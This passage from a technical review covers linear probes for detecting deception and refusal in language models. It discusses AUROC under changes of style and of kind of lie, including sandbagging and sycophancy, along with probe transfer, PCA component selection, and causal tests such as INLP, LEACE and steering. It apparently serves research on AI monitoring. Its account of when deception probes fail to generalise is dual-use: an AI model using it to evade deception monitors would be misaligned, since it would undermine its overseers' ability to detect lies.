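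They then tried other pairs of instructions, some aimed at particular kinds of deception, such as evasion or exaggeration. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 71% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of factual statements explained 2.5%. The pair that did best on a small validation set raised the average AUROC to 0.721, a gain of 0.032. Choosing the best targeted pair for each dataset raised it to 0.797, a gain of 0.108.

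The larger gain comes from choosing each winning probe by its score on the test data, which an operator can't do because they don't know in advance which kind of lie is coming. To check whether matching works without this advantage, the researchers generated a new test set for each of the 16 kinds of deception. Matching helped, but unevenly. The matched probe beat the original probe for 12 kinds and ranked among the top three for 8, compared with about 3 expected from random ranking.

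In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on plainly worded texts, but on eight unfamiliar styles, such as pirate slang, poetry and sarcasm, the average for the largest model fell to 0.485. When Kumar added four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four, the average rose to 0.983. The activations still contained information about deception after a change of style, but a probe trained only on plain text had relied on features that did not carry over to the new styles.

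| Study | Training data | Test data | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natarajan and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B | Original instructions | Ten deception datasets | 0.689 |
| | Best single pair of instructions | The same | 0.721 |
| | Best pair for each dataset, chosen afterwards | The same | 0.797 |
| Kumar, Gemma 3 27B | Plain texts | Eight unfamiliar styles | 0.485 |
| | Plain texts and four styles | Four unfamiliar styles | 0.983 |

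The two studies are compatible because they changed different things. Kumar's probe recovered from a change of style, but the behaviour was always answering factual questions after an instruction to lie. Natarajan and colleagues changed the behaviour. Kumar also found that probes transferred poorly between kinds of deception. The labels in Kumar's main dataset came from the instructions, and the model may have answered correctly in 29% to 41% of the cases labelled "deceptive". The recovered probe may therefore detect an instruction to lie, in any style, more than it detects lying.

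In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes on one model, Llama-3.3-70B, transferred well to some kinds of data and poorly to others. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. The probes' AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them.

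Poor transfer between two datasets therefore doesn't show that the model lacks a shared direction for truth, since training on one dataset may fail to find it. But the joint probe had seen examples of every kind of lie in the test, so its success doesn't show how it would handle a new kind. More powerful detectors also do worse on new kinds of lie. When Anthropic fine-tuned whole language models to recognise their own lies, AUROC was 0.95 on kinds of lie included in training and about 0.70 to 0.75 on kinds left out.

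### A new version of the same model

Developers often replace their models, and retraining every probe each time takes work. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested whether this retraining is necessary. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model made by further training on text from the stronger DeepSeek-R1.

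AUROC differed from the base model's by −0.011 to +0.027 on prompts from the same collection as the training data and by −0.015 to +0.053 on an independent set, even though the difference between the class means had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees.

After a rotation by an angle $\theta$, a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the class difference still lies along the old direction. For 35 degrees the fraction is 82%, so even a rotation this large leaves most of the separation. The probes on the reasoning models kept more of the separation than this calculation predicts, between 88% and 98%. A plausible reason is that part of the rotation was towards directions along which the prompts barely vary, which have little effect on scores.

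Ordinary angles count such directions as much as any other. Ying and colleagues therefore compare two probes with a similarity that takes variance into account:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\ \sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of all the test activations, so the formula equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts. When $w_A$ came from a probe trained on one dataset and $w_B$ from a probe trained on the test dataset, this similarity explained 98% of the variation in the first probe's AUROC across pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The data had an effective dimension below 100 out of 8,192, so thousands of coordinates contributed mostly noise to the ordinary cosine. The formula is more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them,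 because computing $w_B$ requires labels from the new dataset.

Tsatsos's result covers only successors of the same base model. Moving a probe between unrelated models requires a mapping from one set of activations to the other, as in HalluWord. A probe also keeps its faults when it is moved to another model. Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

### Which components to keep

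In several of these failures, the activations contained the needed information, but the probe had learned a direction that didn't work on the new data. Removing some directions before training might therefore help. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested this with PCA in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*.

They used activations from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B ($d = 4{,}096$), averaged over the tokens of each response, because probes on that layer had transferred best between datasets in Ying and colleagues' experiments. They trained the probes on the role-playing scenarios of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, with 59 honest and 172 deceptive responses after they removed the ambiguous ones, and tested them on the two insider-trading tests and sandbagging. They standardised all activations with the means and standard deviations of the training dataset, computed 100 principal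 components from the same dataset, and used logistic regression with a ridge penalty for the probes.

| Probe | Insider trading, report | Insider trading, follow-up question | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source labels, full activations | 0.706 | 0.874 | 0.606 |
| Source labels, 19 components chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | – | 0.662 |
| Source labels, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | – | 0.832 |
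| Target labels, all 100 components | 0.936 | 0.950 | 0.869 |

The last row shows that 100 components were enough to separate honest from deceptive responses in every target. The poor results in the first row must therefore come from the direction the probe learned on the role-plays.

For the third row, Yoo and Skapars chose components by greedy search, starting with none. At each step, they trained a probe on the source texts with each remaining component added in turn, and kept the component that most improved AUROC on the target. They stopped when no addition raised AUROC by more than 0.001. On average, they kept 15 components for the insider-trading report, 8 for the follow-up question and 14 for sandbagging.

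The greedy results are a rough upper bound on what to expect from this approach in practice. The search uses labels from the target texts, which someone monitoring for a new kind of deception wouldn't have. Someone who had them could do slightly better by training a probe on them directly, as the last row shows. The scores aren't simply overfitted, since Yoo and Skapars measured AUROC on a fifth of the target texts that they held out from the search. The bound is only rough because a greedy search can miss the best set.

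Ordinary PCA, which keeps the components with the most variance, failed on both hard targets when it kept as many components as the greedy search. It matched the greedy search only on the follow-up question, where the full probe already did well. The difference in this experiment therefore came from which components were kept, not how many.

A small example shows how dropping a component can improve transfer. Suppose honest and deceptive role-plays differ by 4 standard deviations along a feature specific to role-play, such as a flat "No" at the start of the answer, and by 2 along a perpendicular, more general feature. In the new situation, only the general difference remains. With plenty of training texts, a difference-of-means probe gives these AUROCs:

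| Components kept | Role-plays | New situation |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.999 | 0.74 |
| Role-play feature only | 0.998 | 0.50 |
| General feature only | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The larger class difference gives the role-play feature more variance, so PCA ranks it first. With $k = 1$, the probe is therefore useless in the new situation. Validation on role-plays would favour keeping both features, so neither PCA's ranking nor validation would single out the general feature.

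The components that Yoo and Skapars list are consistent with this. Of the 15 with the largest weights in the source probe, 11 are among the 20 with the highest variance. When the greedy search used all the target texts, it chose sets of 13, 7 and 15 components, of which only 3, 0 and 2 are among those 20.

Ranking components by their weights didn't find the useful ones either. Components with the largest weights in the source probe transferred about as poorly as the full activations. Those with the largest weights in a target-trained probe worked well for the insider-trading report but gave a below-chance AUROC on sandbagging. A likely reason is that some components separate the classes in opposite directions in the two datasets, so weights learned from the source have the wrong sign.

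To choose components without target labels, they used a language model, GPT-5-mini. For each component, it received the eight source examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described how the two groups differed, and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6, and 19 scored 6 in each of two runs. One of these 19 contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details. A component that contrasts medical leave with project updates scored only 3, although the greedy search had picked it for two targets.

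The 19 chosen components closed 78% of the gap between the full probe and the greedy result on the insider-trading report, but only 25% on sandbagging. On both, they did better than either the 19 components with the highest variance or the 81 left over. The insider-trading gain of 0.175 is clearly real, since the standard errors are about 0.03 to 0.04 with 61 deceptive and 194 honest reports. The sandbagging gain of 0.056 is less certain because each score has a standard error of about 0.02.

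Random sets of 19 components would be another useful control. Most of the 100 components have lower variance than the top 19, so even a random set would leave out much of what is specific to role-play.

It is also unclear whether a single set of transferable components exists. The three greedy sets share only five components between any two of them, and none appears in all three. Random sets of the same sizes would share about four. The search may have found a different set for each target, which would help little with an unseen target.

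These results come from one model, one layer and one source dataset of 231 responses. Another source dataset would have different principal components, and a more varied one might give less weight to features specific to role-play. Still, the results show a weakness in choosing $k$ from data of one kind. Ten components appear to be enough for Kumar's plainly worded texts, where AUROC rose from between 0.61 and 0.80 with one component to at least 0.977 with ten, but this may not hold for other styles. The full probes were also nearly perfect on those texts, and the one for the largest model dropped to chance when the style changed. A researcher with several source datasets can make a more relevant comparison by leaving out one whole dataset at a time and choosing $k$ by the score on it.

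## Whether the model uses the direction a probe finds

A probe can accurately predict a property that the transformer doesn't use. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words. They trained a linear probe that was 85% accurate at telling from BERT's activations whether a word begins a phrase, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. When they removed this information from the activations, BERT's accuracy at predicting words went from 94.00% to 94.21%, so the last step of the model apparently didn't use it.

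Earlier layers may still use phrase boundaries. The result is also less clear when BERT can't see the word it has to predict, because accuracy then fell from 57.7% to 56.9%, about 0.6 points more than it did after removing random directions.

### Removing a property

Elazar and colleagues' method has five steps:

1. Train a linear probe for the property on one layer's activations.
2. Remove the probe's direction from every activation, $x' = x - (\hat w^\top x)\,\hat w$, where $\hat w$ is $w$ scaled to length 1.
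3. Train a new probe on the altered activations and remove its direction too. Repeat until a new probe does practically no better than always giving the commonest label.
4. Run the rest of the model on the altered activations and measure how its output changes.
5. Do the same with an equal number of random directions, because removing many directions does damage whatever they contain.

Steps 1 to 3 are called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The table shows the results for five properties. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

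| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| Type of named entity | 94% (86%) | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92% (32%) | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 90% (13%) | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Grammatical relation | 76% (11%) | 738 | 7% | 12% |

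Removing the property with the lowest probe accuracy has the largest effect, but that result is hard to interpret. Removing this property meant removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, which destroys nearly all the information in them.

LEACE removes all linear information about a property in one step. Let $\delta = \mu_+ - \mu_-$ be the difference of the class means, $\mu$ the average activation and $\Sigma$ the covariance of all the activations. With two classes, the formula simplifies to

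$$x' = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta.$$

The fraction measures the property along the discriminant-analysis direction, and the formula subtracts the difference of means multiplied by that fraction. After this, the class means are equal, so no linear probe can have a lower loss than a constant guess. Among linear edits that make the means equal, LEACE changes the activations least.

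For the four statements about cities, the two kinds of removal give:

| Statement | Label | Activation | Logistic regression direction removed | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | (6, 5) | (3.2, 6.4) | (4.5, 5) |
| Tokyo is in Japan | 1 | (2, 1) | (0.8, 1.6) | (1.5, 1) |
| Chicago is in Canada | 0 | (3, 5) | (2.6, 5.2) | (4.5, 5) |
| Hanoi is in Poland | 0 | (1, 1) | (0.6, 1.2) | (1.5, 1) |

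After the logistic regression direction is removed, a new probe still reaches an AUROC of 0.75. After LEACE, each true statement has the same activation as a false one.

The choice of removal method can change the conclusion. When *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT with 18 classes, INLP removed 360 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 6, while LEACE removed 17 and had its largest effect at layer 11.

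LEACE's guarantee is exact only for the activations used to fit it. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, the squared difference between class means that remains on new data scales with $d/n$, so a few hundred labelled texts are probably too few. The language-model experiments in *LEACE* used about four million tokens.

### Adding a direction

Another test, steering, adds the probe's direction instead of removing it. Kazei steered with the probe that predicts whether Qwen3-1.7B will refuse a question or answer it wrongly, changing only the activation at the last token of the prompt.

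On 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, adding a vector along the probe's direction, about as long as the activation, made 97% of replies open with a typical refusal word, such as the "As" in "As of my knowledge cutoff". The share was 10% without the vector and at most 40% with control directions. But only 30% of the replies with the vector added were refusals. Forcing the model to begin with "As", without changing any activation, led to refusals in 37% of replies. The direction therefore controls how the reply opens much more than whether the model declines to answer.

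Probes with nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in how much their directions affect the model's output. Kazei trained one probe on activations before the model's final rescaling and another on activations after it. The first was 88.9% accurate and the second 89.4%, but pushing activations along the first probe's direction made the model open with a refusal in 41% of cases, compared with 92% for the second.

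Shifting the model's activations along a direction that predicted whether answers would be correct had no consistent effect. The largest shift turned 17% of wrong answers into correct ones, whether it was toward "correct" or toward "incorrect".

Even when pushing activations along a direction changes the output, the model may not normally use that direction. Jiang cites earlier work in which an intervention worked through a pathway that is usually dormant.

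### Removing more than the property

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that using a probe to remove a property also removes features that only correlate with it. They prove that this can happen even when the property's own features separate the classes perfectly, because a correlated feature can widen the gap between the classes.

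Suppose the first coordinate of each activation contains the property and the second contains something else. The texts with label 1 are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and those with label 0 are at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). If a probe uses only the first coordinate, the nearest text is 1 away from the boundary. Weighting both coordinates equally increases this distance to 1.41, so a probe trained to maximize the distance will do that.

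Removing that direction moves both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to (0, 0). A model that relies only on the second coordinate then gives both points the same output, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the model had used the property.

Kumar and colleagues produced the same error with real text. They trained a classifier to detect whether one sentence contradicts another. To stop it from relying on negation words, they used only training examples that all contained such words or all lacked them. Removing "negation" with INLP should therefore not have affected its accuracy, but accuracy fell to chance at every correlation they tested between negation and contradiction except zero.

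Elazar and colleagues partly checked for this problem by giving the model the removed labels as an extra input and retraining its output layer. Accuracy returned to 97% for the 12 parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also removed other information. The check is lenient because retraining with the extra labels adds 3 to 4 points even when nothing has been removed.

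LEACE has the same problem, since the difference of class means also includes correlated features. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that if the property is associated with the model's task, equalising the means must either destroy the linear signal for the task or leave the property linearly readable among examples with the same task label. As a remedy, the paper proposes equalising the means separately within each task label.

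### Refitting the probe

A model's behaviour can also stay the same after a probe's direction is removed, even though the model uses the property the probe detects. Suppose the activations contain a property $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$, and a probe uses only the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves $(0, y)$. A new probe can still read the property, and a model that uses the second copy behaves exactly as before.

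Jiang tested how often information survives in this way, using small four-layer networks with $d = 128$. The networks covered five architectures, one of them a transformer, and each network learned one of three tasks: tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones (parity), combining a sequence of permutations, or counting how deeply brackets are nested. Four training runs for each combination of architecture and task produced 60 networks.

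The probes predicted the correct answer from the activations. After Jiang removed one probe direction, a newly trained probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of the 60 networks. On the bracket task, the removal cost the networks up to about a third of their accuracy although the answer was still readable. On the other two tasks the reported loss was at most 4.9%, which could suggest that the networks didn't use the information. (An appendix gives a much larger loss, 32%, for the transformer on parity, so the size of this effect is uncertain.)

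Jiang then applied INLP with a limit of 100 directions. The table gives the transformer's losses as a share of its accuracy above chance.

| Task | Loss, 32 probe directions | Loss, 32 random | Loss, up to 100 probe directions | Loss, same number random | New probe's accuracy afterwards (chance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 52% | 0% | 95% | 0% | 66% (50%) |
| Permutations | 49% | 0% | 97% | 4% | 19% (17%) |
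| Brackets | 83% | 4% | 93% | 59% | 31% (9%) |

Most of the networks' task performance therefore depended on representations that had looked unused when only one direction was removed. This result was likely from the start, because the probes predicted the same answer that the networks had learned to give. A language model has no comparable need to use a representation of its own honesty, for example. Kumar and colleagues' objection also applies to removing up to 100 of 128 dimensions.

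Jiang removed 23 directions from the activations of a Mamba model, which isn't a transformer. A new probe then did no better than chance, but the model's performance didn't change. The model may have used the information in a nonlinear form.

For a property with two values, a researcher can equalise the class means in one step by removing the difference between them, instead of removing dozens of directions. LEACE also equalises the means in one step, but changes the activations less. Refitting a probe on held-out activations is still a worthwhile check because the estimated means contain sampling error.

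### How PCA changes the direction

A probe trained on $k$ principal components can only find directions within their span. Directions outside the span may strongly affect the model, even if excluding them barely lowers the probe's accuracy.

One example is the refusal feature that lies mostly outside Kazei's 16 components, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.37 to any direction in their span. About 60 components were needed to reach a similarity of 0.5, and the span of all 549 activations reached only 0.79. The feature alone separated refusals from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.895, close to the probe's 0.944.

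Pushing the activation along the feature also had a stronger effect than pushing it along the probe's direction. With a push 0.3 times as long as the activation, the model opened with a refusal in 91% of cases for the feature, compared with 35% for the probe's direction.

PCA probably isn't the main reason for this difference. The probe's direction had a similarity of 0.16 to the feature, well below the maximum of 0.37 that its PCA components allowed. The difference of class means, which doesn't require PCA, was also far from the feature. Both methods pick up whatever distinguishes the two groups of questions, including topic and style as well as the signal for the first word.

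Keeping more components can make a causal test harder to interpret. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model as it found paths through small tree diagrams. They trained decoders on 10 principal components to predict each node's depth and the distance between nodes. Removing the six dimensions the decoders used reduced the model's accuracy about as much as removing the top six components of its reasoning activations.

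When Dawes and colleagues raised $k$ from 10 to 50, the decoders' predictions improved substantially, but removing the directions the decoders found changed the model's output much less. The researchers conclude that the model uses the extra directions less.

Another explanation is that the extra components have little variance. Removing a direction along which activations hardly vary may barely change them, even if the model uses that direction. Jiang found such a case in a pretrained Mamba model fine-tuned on parity. Activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one, and removing it lowered accuracy by 0.02%, while removing up to 256 directions lowered it by 89%. Comparing the results with those for random directions matched for variance, as Jiang did, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

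### When it matters

Only causal evidence, not a test score, can settle a claim about mechanism, such as "the model refuses because of this direction". A monitor may need only stable prediction, which a probe can provide even if the model doesn't use the direction it finds.

The counterargument is that signals the model doesn't use are the most likely to fail when the data change. If a behaviour depends on a feature, the feature must be present whenever the model produces the behaviour through the same mechanism. A feature that only accompanies the behaviour can disappear while the behaviour continues, and further training could erase it without hurting the model's performance.

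There is little direct evidence that models use the directions probes find. The direction from Kazei's correctness probe for Qwen3-1.7B had no consistent causal effect, and the probe transferred poorly to other sets of questions. The corresponding probe for Llama 3.2 3B transferred better, keeping 81% of its advantage over always giving the most common label, but Kazei didn't test whether its direction had a causal effect.

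A causal direction can also be too narrow for a monitor. For example, a probe that relied on the signal for starting a response with "As" could miss refusals that start differently.

Kazei's two refusal probes are equally accurate but have effects of 41% and 92%, so comparing them could test the argument. If it is right, the probe with the stronger effect should keep more of its accuracy on unfamiliar questions. Without such comparisons, someone choosing a monitor learns more from testing it on whole datasets left out of training than from removing its direction.
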